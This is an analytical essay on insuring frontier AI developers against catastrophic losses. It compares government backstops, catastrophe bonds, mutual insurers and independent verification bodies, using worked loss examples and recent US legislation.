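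CSIS attributes those amounts to Trout and colleagues, whose own diagram of an AI scheme has only illustrative proportions. CSIS considers the order of payment more important than the exact figures, and wants federal money to come after industry money so that developers still lose something when an accident happens. With a $25 billion industry layer, the government, paying after both layers, would owe $174.5 billion of the invented developer's largest loss. Because that is most of the loss, the statute has to specify whether federal payments have a limit.

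The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state insurance regulators would identify which losses companies can't insure. Congress would then decide whether a federal backstop is needed and, if so, how large it should be. CSIS warns that a backstop created without loss data would be "authorized in the dark".

It makes sense to delay the federal layer until exclusions have been mapped, but there is less reason to wait for loss data. An incident database can show how often chatbots give customers wrong prices, but not whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in 5,000 or one in 50,000, because if things go well it will never record a catastrophe. Congress passed Price-Anderson when commercial nuclear power had almost no record of accidents. It would be more useful to start the federal layer when certain institutions are ready, for example when every developer has posted a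 guarantee for its assessment and an agency has published the criteria for a qualifying event.

CSIS says the statute should set those criteria by defining a category of foundation-model failure and a minimum total loss, and by naming an official to certify the event. Merck's claim for about $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack is a cautionary example. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the parties settled only in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

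The report is less clear about which scheme to copy. Its main findings call for a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme, while its formal recommendation favours the nuclear model. The choice affects who gets help. If a faulty model costs 10,000 businesses $1 million each and no court holds the developer liable, a nuclear-style scheme would pay nothing because there is no liability to cover. A terrorism-style scheme would pay part of any losses the businesses had insured.

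### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise money from investors before an accident. Reti and Weil describe how a catastrophe bond for AI would work:

1. A developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists only to hold the money.
2. Investors buy the bond. The vehicle keeps their cash in safe assets as collateral.
3. The developer pays the investors a coupon every year, which works like an insurance premium.
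4. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money.
5. If the bond ends without a catastrophe, the investors get their money back.

The bond's main advantage over an assessment is that the cash already exists, so victims don't depend on a developer that may be failing. The money is also safe from the developer's other creditors if the contract requires it to go directly to victims rather than through the developer's accounts.

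Holding all that cash is expensive. Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as the expected loss plus a multiple of it. They assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top:

Coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

On a $100 million bond with a 12% coupon, investors receive $12 million a year and lose $2 million on average, for an expected gain of $10 million. A coupon of four to six times the expected loss is high compared with the historical range of roughly two to five times, because investors ask for more when they understand a risk poorly. AI bonds are also less attractive because an AI catastrophe would probably cut the price of technology shares, so investors would lose on both at once, whereas hurricanes don't usually affect the stock market. Reti and Weil suggest that some investors would buy the bonds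 and also bet against technology shares.

The price depends heavily on the assumed 2%. For a bond that paid only after the invented developer's losses exceeded $2 billion, the chance of a payout would be 0.52% a year, and the same formula would give a coupon of 2.6% to 3.6%.

Reti and Weil reached their starting estimate of $350 million to $500 million by assuming that five developers would each pay $10 million a year in coupons. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if governments made the bonds compulsory. Even $5 billion would cover only 2.5% of the $200 billion loss.

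#### When the trigger and the loss differ

The contract has to define the catastrophe in a way investors can check. The gap between what the contract pays and what the accident costs is called basis risk. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger. The thresholds in this table are examples.

| Trigger | Speed | Where payment and loss can differ |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages against the developer | Years | Very little, because the bond pays what the court orders, up to its size |
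| A measurable event, such as an AI system taking over 10,000 outside computers | Days or weeks | A model that helps someone release a pathogen might do $5 billion of damage without triggering the bond. A takeover that did $3 million of damage would release the full amount. |
| AI losses across the industry exceed $10 billion | Months or years | A developer that causes $9 billion of damage alone gets nothing. Another developer's accident can release its bond. |

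A payout that exceeds the damage can be as harmful as one that falls short. A developer that received $100 million after a $3 million accident would have a reason to let the accident happen. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow when a measurable failure occurs and releasing it when a court finds liability. This secures the money early, but victims still have to wait for the court. The contract could shorten the wait by paying medical bills and urgent repairs from escrow immediately. After Three Mile Island, insurers similarly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes.

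Reti and Weil also want bonds to improve safety. Part of each developer's coupon would depend on an index of its safety practices, which independent evaluators would compile. If a good score cut the coupon by two percentage points, a developer with a $100 million bond would save $2 million a year. They add that a failure to sell the bonds might show that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

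It might equally show that investors couldn't judge the risk. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much about AI risk, because the product is complicated and developers know far more than buyers. Somebody would still have to test the models and estimate the losses before the sale. Trout and colleagues also note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market, where investors have much more experience. For AI, bonds look useful as a supplement to a policy of a few hundred million dollars, but they would be unlikely to replace assessments or a government layer adequately.

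### Whether a backstop is a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson call its limit on liability an unjustified subsidy, because nuclear operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money at little cost to taxpayers. CSIS makes a similar case for its AI backstop and argues that the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing if insurers turn out to be able to cover AI.

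A government guarantee has an expected cost even in years when nobody claims on it. If the government guaranteed the $173 billion left uncovered by the scheme with equal assessments, the expected cost would be $34.6 million a year for each developer, or $173 million for all five. There is a 99% chance that none of the five would cause such a loss in a given decade, so the guarantee would almost certainly appear to cost nothing for a long time.

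The government's promise to pay victims doesn't necessarily benefit developers. The invented developer could never have paid the last $173 billion, so if the government only pays the victims, that loss moves from victims to taxpayers and the developer's expected payments don't change. The developer gains if the law also limits its liability to less than it owns, as equal assessments do, or if the promise makes lenders and customers less cautious about dealing with it. A legislature can prevent the first gain by keeping the developer liable for everything it owns and giving the government the right to recover what it paid.

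Trout and colleagues defend backstops by arguing that governments will pay after a disaster anyway, because no government can credibly promise beforehand to let a critical industry collapse or to refuse help to victims. Developers therefore already have an implicit guarantee for free. A formal backstop lets the government ask for something in return, such as fees, security measures or disclosure. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. No private evaluator could produce these scores.

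Fukushima supports the claim that governments step in. But a government that feels obliged to help victims doesn't have to rescue the company that hurt them. The argument therefore justifies charging developers for the public's exposure, but not protecting their shareholders.

Charging afterwards, as the terrorism programme does, would work badly for the largest AI losses. The programme collects from every business with commercial cover, so an AI version might charge a bakery for a developer's accident. Charging only developers would take too long. If each of the five developers earned $10 billion a year and paid a 10% levy on it, they would need about 35 years to repay $173 billion, even if they lost no customers because of the accident. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made people less careful. Carpenter and colleagues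 are more positive and point to official reports that private terrorism cover has grown since the programme began.

The government should therefore collect most of the price before any accident, through a risk-based fee like the one Trout proposes for training runs. People could agree on the probabilities and still dispute the right amount. A fee equal to the expected cost of the $173 billion promise would be 0.02% of the amount covered, or $34.6 million a year for each developer. Reti and Weil's formula implies that investors in a catastrophe bond would want 0.10% to 0.14%, or $173 million to $242 million a year, partly because they would lose the money when they could least afford it. Taxpayers would also be paying in a recession that the same accident may have caused, so a fee equal to the expected cost is probably too low. How much more to charge is a political decision, and the statute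 should specify who makes it.

A surplus in the early years wouldn't show that the fee was high enough, because even a fee that is too low produces a surplus until a large loss occurs. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest net profit. That profit doesn't show that the fees would cover a large loss.

The fee also has to be compulsory. If developers could opt out of the backstop and avoid the fee, they would still expect the government to pay their victims, and the most reckless developers would gain the most by opting out.

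## Making insured developers more careful

Insurance and backstops provide money for victims, but they also leave a developer with less to lose from an accident. Suppose the invented developer could halve its 10% yearly chance of a $100 million accident by spending $4 million a year on safety. Without insurance, this would reduce its expected losses by $5 million a year, so it would spend the $4 million. With a $2 billion policy that pays first, and a premium that stays the same however careful the developer is, the spending would save it nothing.

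Insurance can also make a developer more careful. The firm with the same risks but only $0.5 billion in assets could halve its chance of a $5 billion loss by spending $5 million a year on safeguards. This would save the firm only $1.25 million a year on average, because it can't lose more than it owns. If the law makes it buy the same $2 billion policy and the premium falls with the insurer's expected payouts, the safeguards become worth paying for.

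| Developer and precaution | Yearly saving if uninsured | Saving if insured at a fixed premium | Saving if the premium follows the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion developer, $4 million programme | $5 million | Nothing | $5.9 million |
| $0.5 billion firm, $5 million safeguards | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | $7.1 million |

### Trout's two-step test

Trout proposes a test for whether insurance will reduce harm in an industry. The first step is to find out why uninsured companies take too little care, because an insurer can't improve matters if they already take enough. The second is to ask whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct the problem.

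Besides a lack of assets and the race for market share, Trout cites the industry's shared reputation as a reason developers may take too little care. An AI accident as notorious as Three Mile Island would damage every developer, so each benefits when others prevent one and would rather they paid for it. The company willing to build the most powerful system first is also probably the one that most underestimates the danger, and accidents are too rare for it to learn of its mistake quickly.

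A shortage of money also affects how careful a developer is. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which either a lawsuit or poor profits can put a company out of business. A company that mainly fears the lawsuit may take more care than society needs. One that mainly fears poor profits spends less on safety than its lack of assets alone would predict, which is worrying for AI startups that lose money every year.

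Insurers can't correct all of this. If an insurer only charged a fair premium, its customers would have as much reason as before to release a model ahead of their rivals. Trout therefore expects insurers to enforce a minimum level of safety, but not to achieve the ideal level.

Insurers try harder to make customers careful when a few large ones carry most of the risk, since inspecting one big company costs less than inspecting thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Insurers are worse at preventing losses caused by criminals, because criminals change their methods. They are also worse at preventing losses when claims arrive decades after the carelessness, because premiums then rise too late to change anyone's behaviour.

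An insurer with a $2 billion policy on each of five developers would have plenty of reason to make them more careful, but it is less clear that it could. Most of the experts work for developers, criminals may cause many of the worst losses, and a published model can do harm for years.

### What each tool must specify

A statute should contain the terms that protect victims and the terms that a developer and its insurer would be tempted to leave out. Technical requirements should go in the policy, because the parties can rewrite it every year.

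| Tool | Terms for the statute | Terms for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | A minimum amount, a ban on insuring it elsewhere, and a duty on the insurer to pay victims in full and collect the deductible afterwards | Any amount above the minimum |
| Premium discount | A duty to tell the regulator which precautions earn a discount | The size of each discount, the proof the insurer needs and the date the discount starts |
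| Condition of cover | A rule that the insurer must pay victims even if the developer broke a condition | The safeguards, the deadline for each, and what the developer owes if it misses one |
| Inspection | A right to examine unreleased models, logs and staff, with a duty of confidentiality | The tests, how often they happen and how much notice the developer gets |
| Suspension of cover | Which activities must stop, whom the insurer must tell, and a quick appeal | The failures that allow a suspension and the repairs that end it |
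| Research | Permission for insurers to share the cost and recover it through premiums | The data that the developer must supply |

**Deductibles** have to be large to affect a rich company. At a fixed premium, the invented developer would pay for the $4 million programme only if its deductible were above $80 million. Because $80 million is 0.4% of its assets but 16% of the smaller firm's, a statute could set the minimum deductible as a share of assets. Trout reports that Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue a deductible is just the absence of insurance. He replies that even a small one can change behaviour out of proportion to its size. A company that compares costs as the invented developer does would ignore a small deductible, though Trout may be right about people who dislike small bills.

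**Discounts** attract customers who are already careful, so an insurer can wrongly credit the discount for their safety. Trout cites a US study of car insurance that measured the two effects separately. Safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and they became 30% safer still once they were monitored. An AI insurer could learn something about developers from whether they volunteer for monitoring, but those that refuse may need it most, so the statute should make inspection compulsory.

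If a developer breaks one of the **conditions** of its insurance, the insurer should still pay the victims, then recover what it can from the developer once they have collected. Suppose the $0.5 billion firm removes a required safeguard and causes the $5 billion loss. Victims collect $2.5 billion if the insurer has to pay, but only $0.5 billion if it can refuse. Because the insurer will rarely recover much from a poor firm, it has a good reason to check the safeguard before anything goes wrong.

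**Inspections** can expose the insurer to lawsuits. Trout notes that courts sometimes hold insurers liable when they take on serious safety work for a customer, which discourages insurers from doing that work. A law that places all liability on the developer would remove that risk. But Weil wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. A statute can serve both aims by penalising insurers for statements they knew were false, but not for honestly missing a fault.

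**Suspension** is the most powerful tool when cover is compulsory, because a developer has to stop any activity that isn't covered. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, an insurer with the right to suspend cover could have done so for new hacking tests until OpenAI showed that it had sealed the test environment. Cover for models that customers already use would have to continue, because otherwise any harm those models caused to the public would be uninsured.

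**Research** is worth more to an insurer with many customers. Suppose a project costs $15 million a year and would halve each of five developers' annual chance of a $5 billion loss, from 0.5% to 0.25%. An insurer that sold all five a $2 billion policy would save an expected $25 million a year, while one that insured only one developer would save $5 million. Even the larger insurer would lose money on the project if it had to pass on the whole saving at the next renewal, so the table includes a rule that lets it recover the cost.

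Insurers have paid for such research before. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, and car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the institute began work nearly a decade before the federal government acted. Dattani and Kvist founded the AI insurance company that employs Trout, so all three have a commercial interest in the comparison.

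### Fuel tanks, Chinese polluters and nuclear plants

The best evidence that insurance can prevent accidents comes from US gas stations. In the late 1980s, new federal rules made owners of underground fuel tanks show that they could pay at least $1 million per leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created state funds to cover them. Such funds typically charged $100 a year per tank and got most of their money from a fuel tax. The fee was the same for an old steel tank as for a new one with double walls. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund, so owners there had to buy private insurance at prices that reflected their risk.

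*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compares Michigan with its neighbours, using 14 years of data on individual stations. After the switch, the share of Michigan tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to surrounding states that kept their funds. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million at an average cleanup cost of $125,000. Leaks fell because owners closed or replaced leak-prone tanks before they failed.

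The comparison avoids the usual difficulty with insurance studies, that careful and careless customers choose different policies. State funds were so cheap that almost every owner in a state with a fund used it. Michigan also expected a bigger leak problem than other states when it closed its fund, so leaks there probably wouldn't have fallen if the fund had stayed open. Owners could have hidden leaks from their new insurers, but they risked a fine of $11,000 a day for failing to report one.

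The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it supports risk-based premiums over flat fees but doesn't show that insurance works better than liability alone. On that question, Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes when companies might go bankrupt. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) gives a reason to expect this for small tank owners, who can escape fines through bankruptcy and tend to ignore rules requiring them to manage their risks.

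Trout stretches the Michigan result too far by also using it as evidence about catastrophic pollution. His threshold for a catastrophe is $100 million, or 800 times the cost of the average cleanup. There were about 12,000 new leaks a year nationwide, and an insurer could judge much of a tank's risk from its age and material, but nobody can yet judge a frontier model's risk that way.

Studies of environmental liability insurance in China reach different results. Trout cites a 2022 study by Shiyi Chen and colleagues as evidence that insured firms can become less careful, and a 2023 study by Beibei Shi and colleagues as showing a weak improvement at best. He thinks insurance works less well for frequent, minor pollution than for rare, serious accidents. A simpler explanation may be that the Chinese studies measure firms' environmental performance and emissions, while the Michigan study counts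 accidents. An insurer has little reason to reduce routine emissions that never lead to a claim.

The inspections that American Nuclear Insurers uses to set its surcharges are closer to what an AI insurer would do, but it is harder to tell how many accidents they prevent. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that critical safety incidents at US plants have fallen more than tenfold while output per plant has risen, and attributes much of the improvement to insurers. But a government regulator and the industry's own safety institute also monitored these plants, and there is no group of uninspected plants for comparison.

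### What cyber insurers tried

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and offer discounts for them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance mostly failed to do this and that AI insurance will fail for the same reasons.

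Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires. Some also required particular controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A company could truthfully say it used this control even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Brokers and customers wanted light checks, so an insurer that examined a network thoroughly risked losing business to one that didn't. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security usually saved little.

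Insurers also learned less from claims than officials had hoped. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, and attackers kept adapting. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Even when an insurer paid a claim, it didn't always find out which safeguards the customer had used. The lawyers it supplied to oversee the investigation sometimes kept that information out of the records, in case someone suing the customer obtained them. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and says insurers never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security.

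Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. Companies can keep many AI failures secret, and a victim of malware may never learn that an AI model helped write it. Few insurers employ anyone who can audit a model, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Insurers may still be able to build good risk models for visible, frequent accidents, such as crashes by self-driving cars.

Schwarcz and Wolff also cite a 2025 IBM survey in which 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application had no access controls on their AI systems. They use it to show how hard AI security is to assess. It also suggests that insurers could start by requiring basic measures such as access controls, though they would need the same figure for companies without a breach to tell how much that would help.

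### When lawyers save more than safety

A liability insurer can reduce its payouts by preventing accidents or by defeating claims. Under a negligence rule, defeating claims is often the better investment. Suppose the invented developer has a 10% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and victims can prove carelessness half the time. The insurer then expects to pay $5 million a year. It could spend $1 million a year on lawyers who control what investigators write down, which would cut the victims' chance of winning to 25%. Or it could spend $2 million a year on safety measures beyond what courts require, which would cut the chance of an accident to 6%.

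| Spending | Insurer's saving under negligence | Insurer's saving under strict liability | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million on lawyers | $2.5 million | Nothing | None |
| $2 million on safety | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million |

Under negligence, the insurer in this example gains $1.5 million by hiring lawyers but only breaks even on safety measures. Once it has hired the lawyers, the safety measures would save it just $1 million. Under strict liability, the lawyers would save it nothing, so safety is the better investment.

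Lawyers can also make the next accident more likely by withholding what investigators found. Trout reports that lawyers working for cyber insurers have sometimes kept the findings even from the company that was attacked, so it couldn't learn from them.

Negligence liability can also discourage research. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If one insurer covers every developer and pays for a better safeguard, courts may soon expect all its customers to use it, and those that don't will lose more cases. So the insurer would want every developer to meet the current standard but might resist raising it. This is a serious problem for Trout's plan for a single specialised insurer, unless the legislature also adopts strict liability.

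Under strict liability, lawyers could still dispute whether the model caused the harm and how much the victim lost, so a statute also needs to make developers keep logs and disclose them. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* argues that the usual case for strict liability ignores how much more expensive it would be to compensate injuries through insurance. That objection seems strongest for ordinary injuries, where many victims already have health or property insurance. A legislature could answer much of it by limiting strict liability to severe events.

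### Which replies depend on better design

Trout's most direct reply is that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers, and largely agree on a few controls that every customer must have. This counts against Schwarcz and Wolff's more pessimistic claims. But Trout doesn't show that the tools insurers adopted reduced attacks on their customers. Scanning a frontier developer from outside also wouldn't reveal what an unreleased model does in a test. Trout points out that testers can attack an AI system much more cheaply than a nuclear plant, but an insurer can run such tests only if the developer gives it access.

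Weil argues that insurers have to assess risk accurately because they lose money when they're wrong. Cyber insurers also lost money on their mistakes, yet most kept using questionnaires because they could stay profitable without knowing which customers were careful. Weil acknowledges that having money at risk isn't enough, so he also wants cover to be compulsory, developers to share the costs and each policy to have enough capital behind it. He expects insurers to charge more when a developer is hard to evaluate, which would reward openness. That works only if the developer can't switch to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

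Weil also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as better containment and protection against model theft, make uninsurable disasters less likely too. Whether this is true depends more on the technology than on the law. It is plausible for containment, but a developer would still get almost no discount for a measure that, like the invented developer's $30 million one, prevents only the worst accidents.

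| Problem in cyber insurance | What an AI statute could require | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Customers preferred insurers that made few checks | The same minimum inspection from every insurer | Finding enough qualified inspectors |
| Companies hid attacks | Reports of incidents and near misses to a shared database | Predicting what a new model will do from the failures of old ones |
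| Insurers didn't know which controls worked | A record of the safeguards in use at each incident | Comparing safeguards when serious incidents are rare |
| Lawyers withheld findings | Strict liability for severe events, and disclosure of logs | Disputes about cause and the size of the loss |
| Insurers excluded catastrophes | Cover for named catastrophes | Finding an insurer willing to sell it |

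Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about an AI insurance market that develops without these rules. With them, insurers could plausibly make developers fix known weaknesses, as Michigan's insurers did with old tanks. Insurers seem much less likely to discover which safeguards would prevent a disaster that has never happened. Schwarcz and Wolff would have governments require reporting, audits and tests directly, but they admit that regulators also have trouble deciding which safeguards to demand. A legislature can use both insurance and direct regulation, because to set a discount or suspend cover, an insurer needs the same reports and test results that a regulator collects.

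## Choosing the insurer, the inspector and the supervisor

A legislature that wants insurers to inspect developers has to decide who may act as the insurer, who hires the inspectors who examine the models, and which officials can act when the insurer or the inspector does a bad job. If developers can choose any insurer, the rich ones will probably choose a company they own.

### Five kinds of insurer

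| Insurer | Owner | Source of capital | Incentive to price correctly | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurer | Investors | Investors and reinsurers | Strong for losses it would have to pay | It refuses to sell, excludes catastrophes or charges too little to win customers |
| Captive | The developer it insures | The developer | Weak, because a wrong price only moves money within one group of companies | The developer takes the same risks as before, and no outsider has checked them |
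| Developers' mutual | The developers it insures | Its members and reinsurers | Strong, because each member pays for the others' accidents | One catastrophe weakens every member at once, or large members overcharge a new rival |
| Joint underwriting association (JUA) | The insurers in the pool | Those insurers | Moderate, because each has only a small share at stake | Political pressure keeps premiums too low, or insurers leave the state to avoid joining |
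| Government agency | The public | Fees and taxes | Weak, because officials lose no money if the price is wrong | It charges careful and careless developers the same, and taxpayers cover the shortfall |

Trout wants a mutual to sell the large catastrophe policies he would require. He reports that most of the well-known cases in which insurers made an industry safer involve mutuals. A mutual's members own it, so they keep the savings when accidents fall. They also understand the technology and can put pressure on a careless member. AI companies could also lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies do in similar programmes.

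The running example shows how strong that pressure might be. Suppose five developers like the invented one each put $2 billion into a mutual, which sells each of them a $2 billion policy. Each policy has an expected payout of $20.4 million a year, so every member bears about $4 million a year of each rival's expected losses, compared with only $1 million under Friedman's rule for sharing losses. But each member also bears only a fifth of its own expected losses, so the mutual must charge riskier members more.

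Trout expects a mutual to charge much lower premiums because it returns any surplus to its members, but the cost of the capital those members put in offsets much of the saving. The premium in the example falls from $212 million to $24 million because there are no outside investors to pay. However, each developer ties up $2 billion of its own money, which costs it $160 million a year at the 8% used earlier. The firm with only $0.5 billion in assets couldn't join on those terms, so the mutual would have to buy reinsurance or let smaller members contribute less.

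An insurer owned by the AI developers it covers would probably have no competitors. Trout sees this as an advantage, citing research that found monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. But a new AI company would have to buy compulsory insurance from its rivals, who could overcharge it or use inspections to learn its secrets. The statute should therefore give every developer that must insure the right to join, put independent directors in charge of prices and inspections, and forbid inspectors to share one member's information with another.

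If developers don't form a mutual, Trout would have the government make insurers form a joint underwriting association, much as American Nuclear Insurers was formed. Suppose 100 insurers each took 1% of every policy. Each would lose $20 million if one developer used up its $2 billion limit, and $100 million if all five did. Many insurers could afford those losses. But none would hire its own AI experts with only $20 million at stake per developer, so the pool needs a permanent inspection staff.

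He expects a JUA to charge more than a mutual and prevent fewer losses, so the threat of one could push developers to organise a mutual themselves. The threat is more credible from Congress than from one state, because an insurer can stop doing business in a state whose terms it dislikes.

Trout thinks government compensation funds with flat charges, such as the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, create the worst moral hazard. He considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. An agency could base its charges on risk instead, but developers would lobby it for lower charges, and its officials would lose nothing by agreeing.

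China's government uses state-controlled insurers mainly to speed up technology adoption. In March 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, which name AI as a priority. According to CSIS, the guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilot zones around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed someone's intellectual property or damaged their reputation.

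Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7% for the whole industry. This growth shows that a government can expand the supply of cover, but not that prices reflect risk. A state that owns the insurer and wants the technology to spread has little reason to charge a careless national champion more. CSIS doesn't recommend copying the Chinese system, which also relies on capital controls and faces few lawsuits.

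### Barring captives and weak insurers

Trout would ban pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their parent company. Large companies often use them to comply with insurance mandates. They are cheap partly because they file less with regulators and disclose less to outsiders, which weakens the inspection that the mandate is supposed to produce. Trout also worries that if the richest developers insured themselves, the others would have to find cover in a market with too few customers to support a specialised insurer.

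A developer could evade a simple ban through fronting, which means buying its policy from a respected insurer that then reinsures the whole risk with the developer's captive. The statute should therefore require the insurer, or reinsurers unconnected to the developer, to bear the loss. It should also void any private agreement under which the developer repays the insurer, except for the deductible and any penalty for breaking the policy's conditions.

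Trout would accept only insurers with a high financial-strength rating, such as an A from AM Best, which rates insurers' ability to pay claims. An insurer close to bankruptcy may be tempted to underprice catastrophe cover, since it collects premiums now and couldn't pay for the catastrophe anyway. Trout doesn't expect this to happen often, but thinks highly rated insurers would also find it easier to resist pressure from AI companies to charge less.

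Insurers generally pay for their own ratings, so a supervisor should check their finances separately. A new mutual would have no record for an agency to rate, so Trout's rating rule could exclude the insurer he most wants. The statute could let the mutual start without a rating if it holds enough safe assets to pay the full limit of every policy, and give it a few years to earn one.

### Who should hire the inspectors

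In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". Government would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to choose and pay one. Ball's plan, with its liability shield for certified developers, is a voluntary version of this idea. The private bodies in his plan resemble what recent bills call independent verification organisations (IVOs).

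A public commission would license each body and periodically audit it, and the bodies would write their own technical standards. Ball wants several bodies so that competition limits compliance costs and each can try different methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers. To keep them independent of the industry, he suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping anyone who recently worked for a frontier developer off the boards, or limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience.

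Weil objects that a developer will hire whichever IVO grades it most leniently. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, so the agencies competed partly by being lenient. He would have the developer's insurer inspect it, or hire an independent firm to do so, because the insurer pays when an inspector misses something. If an inspector missed a fault that doubled the invented developer's chance of a $5 billion loss, the insurer behind its $2 billion policy would expect to pay an extra $10 million a year, while an IVO would lose nothing unless someone discovered its mistake.

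Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose tests manufacturers now pay for. Weil replies that Underwriters Laboratories earned its authority while fire insurers were paying, because they lost money when buildings burned. He argues that the present arrangement works because the people who buy an electrical product are mostly the people it could hurt, so they insist on honest tests. But much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought anything from its developer.

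Ball proposes a shared penalty to deter developers from seeking the most lenient private inspector. If an inspector negligently overlooks a client's failures, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid an inspector with careless clients.

This may be a weak deterrent. Suppose the invented developer's losses all come from customers' misuse, so a full shield is worth $39 million a year to it. If choosing a lenient body adds a 1% yearly chance of losing the shield for a year, the expected cost is $390,000 a year. The developer could easily save more than that through less demanding audits. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that certified most of the industry.

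CSIS gives two further replies. It argues that IVOs differ from the old rating agencies because they need a public licence, and because bills in Connecticut and Ohio forbid IVO staff to own shares in the companies they verify or to work for them. CSIS also says that IVOs and insurers can work together, because an insurer that relies on an IVO's report still has its own money at risk. (Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, funded the CSIS report, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.)

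The staff rules would prevent some personal conflicts of interest, but an IVO would still want its clients to hire it again the next year. The second reply is better. It leaves little to dispute, because Weil accepts that an insurer may use outside specialists, and the remaining question is who chooses and pays them.

A small agency could police an IVO by rerunning some of its tests and comparing the results, which would take fewer people than doing all the IVO's work. Weil's further argument, that a government with enough expertise to police IVOs would have little need for them, therefore goes too far.

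He acknowledges a limit to his own solution. For a catastrophe far larger than the policy, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so he would keep public oversight of the largest risks.

For those risks, it would be better if neither the developer nor the insurer chose the inspector. An agency could assign an IVO to each developer, replace it every few years and pay it from a levy on the industry. Insurers could use the results and add their own tests for the losses they cover.

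### What legislatures have done

Legislators have so far paid more attention to inspectors than to insurance. The table covers the main American laws and the federal bill.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers hire an inspector? | Who approves the inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Yes, the largest frontier developers | The federal government would license IVOs |
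| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Signed on 2 June 2026; pilot begins on 1 July 2027 | No | The Department of Consumer Protection may license up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, frontier developers | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | SB 813 doesn't require it | The Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors |

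The FRONTIER Act succeeded a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to Weil, the new bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

According to CSIS, the June draft would have covered developers of cutting-edge models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had a year to retain an IVO licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, with further reviews every six months. The IVO would have seen unredacted documents and reported any weakness in the developer's controls. Developers would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

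Neither version requires insurance. Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could add that requirement, since the bill already provides for licensed inspectors and federal oversight.

In Connecticut, the state decides which harms companies must prevent, and IVOs write the technical criteria. A participating company can use its certification as evidence in court, and the statute defines how much weight it carries. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. Ohio's HB 628, still in committee in August, would go further by presuming that a verified developer isn't liable for the risks the IVO checked. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct or deceived the IVO.

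Illinois requires an audit but sets no standards for the auditor's independence, and CSIS says the same is true of New York's law. A developer could comply by choosing a friendly auditor and filing the report, so Weil's objection applies more strongly to these laws than to the licensed schemes he criticises.

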